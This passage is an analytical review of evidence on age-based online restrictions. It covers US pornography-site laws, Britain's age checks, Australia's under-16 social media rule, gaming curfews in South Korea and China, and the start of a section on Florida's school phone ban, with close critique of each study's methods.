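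The study used a stacked difference-in-differences design to compare each of 15 states with states where Pornhub was still open, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it. For Louisiana, it used the date of the law instead of a block date. In the second month, time on Pornhub fell by 54%, while time on XVideos and XNXX rose. Time on all pornography sites together fell by half a minute per device per week from an average of 6.3 minutes, a drop of 8% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 11%).

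To find out where the time went, the researchers took the 25 most-used sites, which account for about three-quarters of viewing, and sorted them by whether they had restricted access. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on these sites before the restrictions:

- 50 were on sites that never complied, and stayed there
- 30 continued on sites that did comply, which the researchers attribute to VPNs
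- 10 moved from sites that complied to sites that did not
- 10 ended

Counting the same hours by IP address, which shows a website roughly where a device is, would give a very different result. If every site that complied blocked the whole state, those sites' records would show no hours from that state, because the 30 hours watched through VPNs would appear to come from somewhere else.

| | Before | After, in reality | After, by IP address |
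|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that complied | 50 hours | 30 hours | 0 hours |
| Sites that did not | 50 hours | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| All sites | 100 hours | 90 hours | 60 hours |

The count would record all 50 hours at the complying sites as lost, although 30 of them continued through VPNs. If it included the rival sites, it would still show a fall of 40 hours instead of the actual 10. A comparison between states could count the 30 VPN hours twice, as in the earlier example of website visits from two states, and show a fall of 70 hours.

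This calls for caution about studies that use aggregate traffic data, which often rely on IP addresses. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared visits to 24 popular sites in five states with a law and ten without. According to Brown and colleagues, the study found that visits fell overall and shifted towards the sites that did not comply. The shift fits the Comscore evidence well, but if the study located visitors by IP address, some of the overall fall may be due to VPN use.

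The 30 hours are the least certain part of the breakdown. Comscore doesn't record whether someone is using a VPN, so Brown and colleagues infer it from how long people kept using sites that had restricted access. That inference is reasonable for Pornhub, which wouldn't load without a VPN in any of these states except Louisiana. In the main analysis, 46% of the time spent on Pornhub continued after the block. When they included only areas where more than 80% of people live in one state, the figure was about 40%, so some of the apparent VPN use probably came from devices assigned to the wrong state.

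The other sites that complied are a bigger problem. The paper's figures imply that more than half of the 30 hours were on these sites, where viewing fell by only about a fifth. Some of them check ages instead of blocking everyone, so adults could have passed the check and kept watching legally. The researchers think such cases are rare because Pornhub accounts for "the vast majority" of time on complying sites, but their figures put its share at 59%. They also classified sites partly by whether the sites restricted access in May 2026, long after the data end, so some may have been open throughout the period studied. Thirty hours is therefore better read as an upper limit on VPN use. The estimate that 10 hours of viewing stopped doesn't depend on how the researchers classified the sites.

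That estimate also has limits. Computers make up 87% of the devices in the panel, but Pornhub gets about 92% of its US visits from mobile devices, and the software can't track private browsing. The data follow each state for only about two months. Total viewing was down by about 3% in the first month and 8% in the second, so the effect may still have been growing. Some of the lost viewing may have moved to social media, but the estimated increases on TikTok and Reddit are imprecise and too small to account for most of it.

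### Can young adults stand in for teenagers?

Comscore's panel includes only adults, but Brown and colleagues suggest using people aged 18 to 24 as a guide to teenagers, because the two groups probably have similar online habits. These young adults reduced their viewing less than people aged 25 to 44 did, apparently because they used VPNs more. If teenagers behave the same way, the laws affected them less than they affected most adults.

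The researchers also compared viewing on computers in households with and without children. Viewing fell more in households with children, which would suggest a larger effect on minors. But parents may have responded differently from other adults, and nobody knows how much of the viewing on those computers was by children. The researchers call the evidence on minors inconclusive because the two tests gave opposite results.

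The comparison with young adults is most convincing where a site blocks everyone, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old then face the same obstacle. The 19-year-old is still more likely to have a bank card to pay for a VPN and less likely to have parental controls on their phone. Where a site checks ages, the comparison largely fails because only the 19-year-old can pass honestly. Adults' behaviour also can't show how often a nine-year-old comes across pornography by accident.

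Viewing fell by 15% or less in every group of adults the researchers examined. It could have fallen much more among teenagers, but only if they responded differently from all of these groups. The laws also exempt social media, where teenagers can easily find pornography. In a 2023 US survey that Brown and colleagues cite, 44% of the teenagers who deliberately watched pornography did so weekly on pornography sites, and 38% did so weekly on social media.

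### Britain's checks

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites that host users' videos to use "highly effective" age checks, such as facial age estimation or matching a face to an identity document. Pornhub, XVideos and XNXX complied and stayed open to adults who passed. By June 2026, all of the ten most popular sites and 64 of the top 100 had checks, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the country's communications regulator. Britain is therefore a better test of age checks themselves than most US states. But the rule covered the whole country at once, so there is no region to use for comparison.

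The size of the fall in visits depends heavily on the starting point. Visits to Pornhub fell by 31% between July and August 2025, according to Ofcom figures reported by the news site DIGIT. But the site had 9.8 million visitors that August, only 13% fewer than the 11.3 million it had a year earlier. The number later dropped to 7.2 million, 36% below August 2024, according to Briefly's *UK porn traffic down since beginning of age checks*, while XVideos was down by 27% and Chaturbate, a live-video site, by 18%. In December, Ofcom said visits to pornography sites had fallen by a third since July, as reported in MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025).

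A study of Australia's account rule, published in the medical journal BMJ, cites a 30% to 50% fall in access after the British checks. The Ofcom figures above fit the lower end of that range, and none reaches 50%. They also count visits by people of all ages. Some of the missing visitors will be adults who didn't want to show their face or identity documents, and others will have switched to a VPN or another site.

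Ofcom also tracked traffic to 58 sites. Visits fell sharply at the sites that introduced checks and stayed broadly stable at those that never did, although 10 of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors. One went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. Because the sites without checks gain some of the visitors that the others lose, using them as a comparison group would exaggerate the effect of the checks. Ofcom also estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 such sites, so data on 58 cannot show where everyone went.

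The number of daily VPN users rose quickly from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to 900,000 by November. The UK government's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* notes that nobody knows whether adults or children drove the spike. When Ofcom surveyed children aged 11 to 17 in March 2026, 5% said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. The true figure may be higher, since children may not want to admit it.

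Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) provides the closest evidence on children. Between October 2025 and March 2026, researchers tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14, each for 28 days. In that time, 8% of the children opened a pornography site, and 4% opened at least one without an age check. Most visits (87%) lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left.

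Some children kept looking for pornography. About 62% of those who opened a pornography site had reached one through a search engine at least once, and one 14-year-old boy searched for "video for age verification", apparently to fool a facial check. Nearly half of the 257 sites the children opened had no age check.

Ofcom argues that Pornhub's check, which then covered the whole site, was effective in stopping children. Its main evidence comes from five children who visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one, done before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more pornography sites than before. Before the checks, one boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and visited no other pornography site. Afterwards, he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one that had no check. Across all the children in the later study,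 15% of visits to Pornhub lasted more than two minutes, a larger share than for any other site Ofcom lists. These were only about ten visits, and some may have been to the non-pornographic material that Pornhub added to its landing page in February 2026, but they suggest that the check may not have stopped every child.

Turning on a VPN on an iPhone switches off the tracking software, so the study can miss children who use VPNs to get round the checks. Ofcom also left one child out of most of its averages because that child accounted for more than half of all the time spent on pornography sites, none of it on sites with checks. Children who visited pornography sites spent an average of 26 minutes a month on them if that child is excluded, and 68 minutes if the child is included. The lower figure is closer to what most of these children did, but a regulator concerned about harm can't ignore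 the heaviest user.

The study can't show whether fewer children now see pornography. After the earlier study, Ofcom changed how it recruited families and checked their data, so it advises against comparing the two studies. It plans another round later in 2026, which could show whether children's visits are still changing, but it can no longer collect comparable data from before the age checks began.

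## What has Australia's minimum age for social media accounts changed?

Australia has the baseline data that Ofcom lacks. Its regulator, eSafety, and a team of public health researchers each surveyed families just before the account rule began on 10 December 2025. Both found that most under-16s were still using the restricted platforms three months later, and eSafety found that fewer had accounts than before. Neither can estimate with much confidence how much difference the law made, because it started nationwide on the same day.

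### A whole country at once

Researchers studying the American pornography laws could compare Texas with states where Pornhub was still available. Australia's minimum age applies nationwide, so there is no group of Australian 14-year-olds still under the old rules, and researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened without the change.

The easiest test, a simple comparison of the same children before and after the rule began, is especially weak here because the rule began just before the long summer school holidays.

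An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before the law instead of one. Researchers fit a trend to those measurements, extend it past the law's start date and compare it with what happened. Suppose that under-16s' time on restricted platforms had been falling by one minute a month for a year and stood at 108 minutes a day in November. If that trend had continued, the figure for March would have been 104 minutes. If the actual figure is 94, the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 10 minutes, compared with 14 in a simple before-and-after comparison.

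With several years of monthly data, researchers can also allow for school holidays, but they still can't separate the law's effect from the effects of anything else that happened in the same month. eSafety ran only one survey before the law, so this method won't work on its survey data. It also plans to use administrative records, which often go back much further.

Researchers could also compare Australia with another country, but suitable countries are becoming harder to find as more governments prepare similar laws. The British government announced one in June 2026.

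Researchers can also compare Australians just under the law's age limit with those just over it. This is the only comparison that doesn't require data from another country or from earlier years.

### Either side of a sixteenth birthday

Regression discontinuity measures how much social media use jumps at the sixteenth birthday. Teenagers aged 15 years and 11 months are much like those aged 16 years and one month, except that platforms must try to stop only the younger group from having accounts, so the law is the likely reason for any jump.

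Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, published in the BMJ. They recruited 436 Australians aged 12 to 16 before the law began and surveyed 408 of them again about three months afterward. One of their two main outcomes was whether a participant had used social media every day in the past week.

Simply comparing the averages on each side of the birthday would be misleading, because older teenagers use social media more. Suppose daily use rises by one percentage point with each month of age. Teenagers in the seven months below 16 are on average seven months younger than those in the seven months above it, so their daily use would be seven points lower without any law. To avoid this, researchers fit a straight line to the data on each side and compare the two lines at the birthday itself. If the line for the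 younger group reaches 70% there and the line for the older group starts at 85%, the estimated effect is

70 − 85 = −15 points.

Researchers must also decide how close to 16 a teenager has to be. A wide age range brings in more people, but a straight line is then less likely to describe them all. Software chose the range that best balanced these two problems, which for daily use was 225 days on either side. Teenagers nearer the birthday also counted for more:

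weight = 1 − (days from sixteenth birthday ÷ 225).

A teenager 112 days from their birthday therefore had about half the weight of one on their birthday. The researchers sorted teenagers only by age, whether or not they had lost an account, so the result is an intention-to-treat effect.

Of the 408 teenagers, 87 were close enough to 16 to be included in this analysis, 49 below the cut-off and 38 above it. The estimated effect was −0.05, or five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to 0.83. The estimate appears in the article as −0.05 in one place and 0.05 in another, with no explanation of which group was subtracted from which, so even the direction of the effect is unclear.

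An interval from −92 to 83 points rules out almost nothing. The data are compatible with a law that all but ended daily use among 15-year-olds, and with one that did nothing at all. The width of the interval implies a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of about 45 points:

(0.83 + 0.92) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.45.

Barnes and colleagues had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a 45-point gap, with daily use at 90% on one side of the birthday and 45% on the other. But the standard error was as large as the gap itself, so the chance was only about 11% at the strict significance level they had chosen. An 80% chance would have required a true gap of more than 100 points, which is impossible.

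The plan assumed 450 teenagers spread evenly between the ages of 14 and 17. Almost a third of those recruited were 12 or 13, too young to be counted, and only 100 were 16 or over at the follow-up. The 45-point gap was also very ambitious. The researchers cite the same two sources for it as for the 30% to 50% fall after Britain's age checks, so they seem to have expected Australia's rule to work as well as Britain's did on the most optimistic figure.

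Much smaller effects would matter. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, the protocol for another study of the law, reports early estimates that account closures would affect about 1.2 million young people. A fall of five percentage points in daily use among them would mean about 60,000 fewer daily users.

The result for the other main outcome, time spent on social media, was more precise because the software chose a wider age range, which brought 135 teenagers into the analysis. The estimate was −0.35 on a seven-point scale, where one point is roughly an hour a day. Its interval ran from −1.65 to 0.96, so the true effect could be more than an hour and a half a day in one direction or nearly an hour in the other. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small and conclude only that there was "insufficient evidence" of a substantial early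 effect.

### What else changes at 16

Even with a larger sample, regression discontinuity works only if nothing else that affects social media use changes abruptly at the cut-off. In most Australian states, 16 is also the age of consent and the minimum age for a learner's driving licence, and some teenagers leave school around then. Barnes and colleagues tested this assumption and found signs that it might not hold. The share of teenagers from better-off areas jumped at the cut-off, and both main outcomes were already related to age before the law began.

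The law had also covered some of the older group. The researchers used each teenager's age at the follow-up, so anyone up to three months past 16 by then had still been 15 when the law started. Some of these teenagers may have lost accounts and not yet reopened them. If birthdays were evenly spread, they made up nearly two-thirds of the older group's statistical weight. The law could also affect older teenagers through their friends, since a 16-year-old whose 15-year-old friends leave an app has less reason to open it. In both cases, the gap at 16 would understate the law's effect.

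These problems get worse with time. Barnes and colleagues plan another survey for December 2026, a year after the law began. By then, every teenager who turned 16 in the previous 12 months will have spent part of that year under the law. A jump at 16 will therefore show what happens when the restriction ends, but not how a 16-year-old who was never restricted would behave.

Even a perfect study of this kind measures the effect only at the age cut-off. A 15-year-old who will be allowed an account in three weeks may see little point in giving theirs up. A 10-year-old who has never had an account might respond differently, and the researchers suspect that the law will do most for children who haven't started using social media.

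### A 17-point fall from the same survey

The survey contains a more striking number that uses far more of the teenagers. Between the two waves, daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Using the older group as the comparison in a difference-in-differences calculation, the counts in the article give

(124/179 − 153/197) − (86/97 − 80/100) ≈ −8.4 − 8.7 ≈ −17 points.

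If the four figures came from separate samples, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points, giving an interval from −31 to −4. That looks like evidence of a substantial effect. Barnes and colleagues report the percentages but don't calculate this interval, and they were right to be cautious.

Half of the 17 points comes from a rise in daily use among the older teenagers. The calculation assumes that use among 14- and 15-year-olds would have risen by as much without the law. But that rise amounts to 86 daily users instead of 80 in a group of about 100, which could easily be chance. Older teenagers may also have been finishing exams or starting jobs between the surveys. Only one survey was done before the law, so nobody can check whether the two age groups had been following parallel trends.

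The researchers also asked whether teenagers had used at least one of the restricted platforms every day, which is closer to what the law is about. That question gives a very different answer:

| Daily use of | Ages 14–15, before | Ages 14–15, after | Ages 16+, before | Ages 16+, after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any social media | 78% | 69% | 80% | 89% | −17 points |
| A restricted platform | 77% | 65% | 89% | 85% | −8 points |

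The older teenagers' use now falls slightly, and the estimated effect is less than half as large. Its interval, about −21 to 5, includes zero.

Some answers in the table also contradict each other. Before the law, 89 of the 100 older teenagers said they used a restricted platform every day, but only 80 said they used any social media every day. Perhaps some watch YouTube daily and don't think of it as social media. Inconsistent answers from at least nine people in a group of 100 can create or erase an effect of this size. The survey gives some reason to suspect that the law reduced daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds, but it can't show by how much.

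### Fewer accounts, almost as much use

The larger survey is from the regulator, eSafety. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design it and reviewed the results. Account-holding among 10- to 15-year-olds fell by about ten percentage points, but use of the restricted platforms fell by only about four.

Much of that difference probably comes from YouTube. The share of children with a YouTube account fell from 33.2% to 23.3%, the largest drop for any platform, but the share who used YouTube did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The share with an account also fell on TikTok, from 28.2% to 21.7%, and on Snapchat, from 28.6% to 23.3%. Snapchat was the only platform where use also fell significantly, from 31.5% to 27.9%.

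Losing a YouTube account while continuing to watch isn't necessarily pointless. A logged-out child can't post or comment and may get less personalised recommendations.

Children kept their accounts mainly because platforms had not yet asked them to confirm their age. eSafety also found that 37.1% of the children who still had an account had given an age of 16 or over, and 18.2% said the platform had wrongly estimated their age. Few had needed a VPN or a parent's help. Similarly, Barnes and colleagues found that among the 14- and 15-year-olds who still used restricted platforms, 68% used their own account, 19% a fake one and 2% a VPN or similar tool. Pornography sites differ because Pornhub blocked whole states, which left users no easier way in than a VPN.

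Some activity moved elsewhere. Children reported using messaging apps and online games more often than before, and the share using Pinterest, which eSafety had not classed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Reddit use also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, although the law does cover Reddit. The children were also a few months older, so the law does not explain all of these increases.

The drop in parents' awareness of their children's social media use appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some may have assumed that the law had stopped their children from using social media. Others may have become less willing to say in a government survey that their child was on a restricted platform.

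Children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, offline activities or problems with overuse, and 65.4% said the restrictions had not affected them. This is unsurprising, since so few had stopped using the platforms.

Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that eSafety found "no statistically significant change" in how much children used AI chatbots, an obvious alternative to talking to friends on social media. eSafety could have missed a small change, particularly because it used a stricter threshold for significance than most researchers do. When Barnes and colleagues asked teenagers whether their time with AI companions had changed, between 23% and 40% of each age group said they now spent less, and between 8% and 12% said more. The same pattern appeared among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover, so the law is unlikely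 to be the main reason. The Australian evidence so far gives no sign that the law pushed children towards chatbots, but it doesn't show what would happen if large numbers of them actually lost access to social media.

### When participants drop out

At three months, eSafety questioned only a small part of its original sample to avoid tiring families. It expects many participants to drop out, so it will need the rest of the sample later. If only 450 children remain in the last wave, due in late 2027, a percentage near 50% will have a margin of error of almost five points, and the margin will be larger for any single age group or gender. eSafety is also tracking some children's phone use to avoid relying on their memory, but that group may shrink to 127 children, which would raise the margin to nearly nine points.

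Which children drop out of a study matters as much as how many do. Suppose 40 of 100 children are heavy users of social media. If half of the heavy users leave and only a quarter of the others do, heavy users make up 20 of the remaining 65, or 31%. The share has fallen nine points even though no child's use has changed. eSafety avoids this mistake by comparing only children who answered both surveys, but those children may no longer be typical of the country.

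The BMJ article reports that the share of under-16s who had used a restricted platform in the past week fell from about 96% to 88%, but most of that fall seems to come from how the later figure was calculated. Barnes and colleagues calculated it as a share of everyone they had recruited, including those who never answered the second survey, which in effect counts every dropout as a non-user. Without the dropouts, the later figure is about 95%.

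### Waiting for friends to leave

Teenagers mostly use social media to be with other teenagers, so one person's decision to leave depends on what their friends do. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Australian law could therefore fail even if many teenagers stop using the platforms at first. Teenagers said they would want two out of three of their peers to adhere to the ban before they did. The paper estimates that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were adhering four months after the ban began. Two months later, adherence had fallen to about 5%.

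The argument rests on a tipping-point model, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed in the 1970s. Each person has a threshold, the share of others who must do something before they will do it too. Imagine 100 teenagers with these thresholds:

| Number of teenagers | Will adhere if at least this share of the group does |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 70 | 80% |

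Suppose that platforms close some accounts and 25 of the 100 teenagers stop using the platforms. At 25% adherence, only the 15 teenagers with thresholds of 0% or 10% are content to stay away, so the other ten find a way back. Those 15 are still content at 15%, so adherence stays there. If stricter enforcement got 60 teenagers off the platforms, adherence would still fall to 30%, then 20%, then 15%. But if it got 80 of them off, all 100 would be content to stay away, and adherence would probably last even if enforcement later relaxed.

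In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, adherence rises when F(x) is greater than x, falls when it is less, and can settle only where

F(x) = x.

So the average threshold isn't enough to predict the outcome. In this example the average is 63%, but the group can settle at either 15% or 100%. The outcome also depends on how the thresholds are spread and how far enforcement raises adherence before teenagers start returning to social media.

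An earlier version of the paper, *Why Bans Fail* (2026), estimated F from a survey of 328 teenagers and found that adherence could settle only at about 15%. A policy brief of the same title (2026) used a larger sample and lowered that level to the low single digits. The later figure of 5% fits the revised prediction well. But a prediction that changes this much with a new sample isn't very precise, and people are often wrong about what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

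The estimate of current adherence is also less certain than it looks. In the earlier version, 63.8% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of Australians aged 16 to 18. Bursztyn and colleagues took the older group's figure as what the younger group would have done without the law, which gives

1 − 63.8/87.1 ≈ 27%.

The figure is 35% if the comparison is instead with American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom had used the platforms. The BMJ survey, carried out at about the same time, gives a much lower figure. At least 89% of its 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 96% of the older group, so the same formula gives 7% at most. Neither survey sampled teenagers at random, and Barnes and colleagues recruited partly through social media advertisements, which probably attracted keen users.

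Two surveys from roughly the same months can therefore differ by 20 points, which is as large as the later fall from 25% to 5%. That fall might reflect differences in who answered as well as changes in what teenagers did. All of these figures are also based on a stricter test than the law's, because they count a teenager who watches YouTube without an account as failing to adhere.

The evidence that friends affect whether teenagers stay on the platforms is suggestive but not conclusive. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who believed that more of their five closest friends were still on the platforms, 80.9% used them, compared with 36.5% of those who believed that fewer were. Friends may influence each other, but teenagers also choose friends who like the same things, and some assume that their friends behave as they do. Teenagers who leave have more reason to return if popular teenagers stay, and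 in the same survey, 44% of teenagers said that those who complied with the minimum age were less popular, while only 5% said they were more popular.

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest basing the restriction on school year instead of age, so that whole classes face the same rule. As an alternative to banning accounts, they suggest encouraging the use of apps that limit time. Bursztyn runs a company that makes digital wellness tools, Duckworth advises it, and both own shares in it. These interests are relevant to the case for time-limiting apps, but they don't undermine the survey.

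The model describes teenagers who can choose to return to social media, so the law has the best chance of working where platforms enforce it well. If a 14-year-old can't open an account, nobody has to persuade them to stay off. The researchers note that stricter age checks or automatic removal of accounts could change the outcome.

Peer effects also complicate eSafety's plan to compare children who kept their accounts with children who did not. The children who left are probably younger and have fewer friends on the platforms. If they are lonelier, it may be because the law cut them off from friends, or because lonely children found it easier to leave. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the survey measured.

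Even a perfect comparison based on the few children who comply under weak enforcement couldn't show what would happen if nearly everyone complied. A child who leaves social media while every friend stays loses a lot of company, but if the whole class leaves, they may start meeting in the park.

### Enforcement is still changing

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the weak early results. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said of the BMJ study that the Australian research all points to the conclusion that "a simple ban is ineffective". The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that platforms had barely begun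 checking ages, so nobody has properly tested the law.

The companies stand to gain from more checks, but they are right that these surveys can't show what strict enforcement would achieve. As Amrit Kaur Purba wrote in a BMJ commentary, "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one" (quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, 2026).

Australia is now trying to enforce the minimum age more firmly. In March 2026, the regulator, eSafety, announced investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June, the government said it would double the maximum fine and let eSafety compel companies to provide evidence of what they had done, according to Reuters' *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms* (2026). The maximum is now A$109.2 million, and eSafety can summon current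 and former employees for questioning, according to 凤凰网's *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg interview with Anika Wells, the communications minister. Wells said in October that she expected eSafety to take all five platforms to the Federal Court and that it was using its new powers to prepare.

Later surveys will therefore measure a different intervention from the one that children experienced in March. eSafety scheduled a second follow-up for June and July 2026 and a third for November and December. If use falls sharply in those surveys, tougher enforcement will be one possible reason, along with shifting norms and other changes. Researchers could learn more if they knew exactly when each platform tightened its checks. For example, if Snapchat use fell just after Snapchat tightened its checks, and TikTok use didn't fall until TikTok did the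 same, it would be hard to attribute those falls to a general change in teenage habits.

The High Court may strike down the law before its slower effects appear. On 3 and 4 November 2026, it heard two challenges, one from a rights group called the Digital Freedom Project and one from Reddit. The group argues that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). Reddit raises similar objections, adds concerns about privacy, and says it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms. The government defended the law as a "modest" measure to minimise harm (Reuters, 2026, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*).

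If the judges strike down the law, they will create another natural experiment. If the number of under-16s with accounts rose soon afterwards, that would strengthen the case that the law had been keeping the number down.

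## Did limits on gaming hours and school phones change behaviour?

Australia's account rule is only a year old, but limits on gaming hours have existed for much longer. Schools that restrict phones already record attendance, discipline and test scores. Researchers can therefore follow both kinds of limit well past the first few months. The strictest limits seem to have reduced use during the hours they covered. There is much less evidence that children slept, learned or felt better as a result, and some first-year effects later faded or reversed.

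### South Korea's midnight curfew

In November 2011, South Korea began requiring online game companies to block players under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The government wanted to prevent internet addiction and help children get enough sleep. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) looked for both effects in national surveys of about 244,000 adolescents between 2011 and 2015. It used difference-in-differences to compare adolescents aged 15 or under with those 16 or over, whom the law did not cover.

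The younger group's internet use fell slightly compared with the older group's, but the difference soon disappeared. The intervals below are approximate and were calculated from the study's p-values.

| Year | Estimated effect on daily internet use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −3.6 minutes | −5.8 to −1.5 |
| 2013 | −3.2 minutes | −5.7 to −0.7 |
| 2014 | −1.1 minutes | −3.7 to 1.4 |
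| 2015 | +2.2 minutes | −0.5 to 4.9 |

The study found no effect on internet addiction or hours of sleep.

An average this small can hide a large change for a few children, because the law could directly affect only those who would otherwise have been playing after midnight. If 6% of under-16s each lost an hour of play a night, average play would fall by 3.6 minutes, and average sleep would rise by at most the same amount. So the curfew did little for adolescents as a group, but we can't tell from the study how it affected the night-time players.

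It is also unclear why the effect faded. The surveys measured all internet use, but the law covered computer games and not phone games, although the government considered extending it to them (Sang, Park and Seo, 2016, *Mobile Game Regulation in South Korea*). If younger adolescents were getting smartphones faster than older ones, their internet use would have caught up regardless of the law. The comparison group also changed, because a 17-year-old surveyed in 2015 had been about 13 when the law began and had spent more than two years under it. If the curfew had a lasting effect on habits, this would have made the two groups more alike. The study also has only one year of baseline data, which is too little to check whether the groups followed parallel trends before the law.

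One side effect of the law was that Minecraft, a building game popular with primary school children, was classified as adults-only in South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shutdown Policy, Let There Be No Second Mistake*. In August 2021 the government announced that it would abolish the curfew, saying that it had no positive effect and that gaming had changed, as Bahk reported in *Korea to lift game curfew for children*. The repeal took effect on 1 January 2022 and left a system that lets parents limit their children's hours, according to Ungovr's *South Korea*.

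### Seven billion hours of play in China

China went much further. From November 2019, game companies had to limit under-18s to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and keep them out between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, the limit has been one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined the 2019 rule using automatic records of play instead of surveys. The records came from Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build games and track how long people play them. They cover 7.04 billion hours of play in China, across more than a million games and 2.4 billion player profiles, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after it.

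The researchers counted play as heavy if a profile was active for more than four hours a day on six days of the week. Any minor who obeyed the rule would fall far below that. The share of profiles with heavy play in a given week nevertheless rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, which gives an odds ratio of

(0.88 / 99.12) / (0.77 / 99.23) ≈ 1.14.

The researchers had decided in advance that an odds ratio below 2 would be too small to matter, so they don't claim that the rule backfired. Belgium, Poland, Russia and several other countries without such a rule had larger increases over the same weeks. When they compared Chinese accounts with accounts elsewhere in East Asia, the researchers found no significant change in heavy play or average playing time.

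The Unity data can't show whether minors played less, because the records don't include ages. Tencent, a Chinese games company, said that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in the Unity data, and the rule stopped all of them, the share of heavy play would fall only from 0.77% to 0.72%, an odds ratio of 0.94. If minors made up a fifth of the heavy players, the odds ratio under perfect compliance would be 0.80. Odds ratios comparing single weeks before and after the rule range from 0.61 to 1.68, so ordinary fluctuations could hide the effect even if every minor complied.

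Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults may have played more while minors played less, but they consider it most plausible that the policy was ineffective. Their data show only that the rule did not visibly reduce heavy play among adults and minors combined in these games. Unity's records also come mostly from small developers, which may have complied less than Tencent did. Some minors may have moved to small companies' games when the big companies shut them out.

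The researchers repeated the analysis for the 2021 rule and again found no fall in heavy play, which rose from 0.44% to 0.59% of profiles. The missing ages are just as much of a problem here.

### What minors did after the 2021 rule

*Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) used a national household survey to compare minors with 18- and 19-year-olds. It found that China's 2021 limit on gaming hours sharply reduced minors' gaming and internet use, with "substantial but incomplete compliance".

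In the working version of the paper, Wang estimates that among high-school pupils aged 16 and over, the rule cut minors' internet use by 56 minutes a day, from an average of 259. The share of minors who played games at all fell by about 10 percentage points, from 58%. When Wang included 16- to 19-year-olds who weren't in high school, the fall in internet use was still large, but the fall in gaming was small and not statistically significant. The 90-minute limit was already in force at the time of the earlier survey, in 2020, so these estimates cover only the effect of tightening it.

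The 56 minutes may be too high. Wang cites figures suggesting that a typical high-school pupil played for about 1.23 hours a day under the earlier limit. The 2021 rule allows three hours in an ordinary week, or 0.43 hours a day, so full compliance would save

1.23 − 0.43 = 0.80 hours, or 48 minutes a day.

About a third of minors got round the rule by using a parent's account. The extra minutes could be sampling error, as the survey reached fewer than a thousand people of this age each time. Minors may also have spent less time on other online activities, or something besides the rule may have changed their habits. The comparison group is mostly pupils close to their college entrance exam, whose behaviour may not show what 16-year-olds would have done without the rule.

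Other evidence also points to a real fall in gaming. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time, addiction, and emotion* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied rural adolescents and, by Wang's account, found a substantial drop in weekly phone gaming after the two rules. *Restricting Minors’ Online Gaming*, a separate study of app use by Wang, found that gaming fell while use of social media and e-books rose.

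Wang found no evidence that the time minors gained led them to study more, rank higher in their class or report better health, and their wellbeing declined slightly. Wang also looked at a mock college entrance exam that 19,203 pupils in Binzhou sat in January 2022. Pupils who had turned 18 during the autumn could play freely from their birthday, so if gaming harms learning, each extra day of freedom should have lowered their scores a little. Wang therefore tested whether the slope of scores with age changed at 18, using a variant of regression discontinuity called a regression kink design, and found no robust effect overall. Scores declined modestly after 18 among pupils on the academic track and in areas with high internet coverage, but a pattern in a few subgroups is weak evidence when the overall result is null.

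### Florida's phone ban in its first and second years

In 2023 Florida became the first US state to restrict phones in schools statewide, with a law that bans them during lessons. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) studies a Florida district, one of the ten largest in the country, that told pupils to keep phones silenced and in their bags all day.

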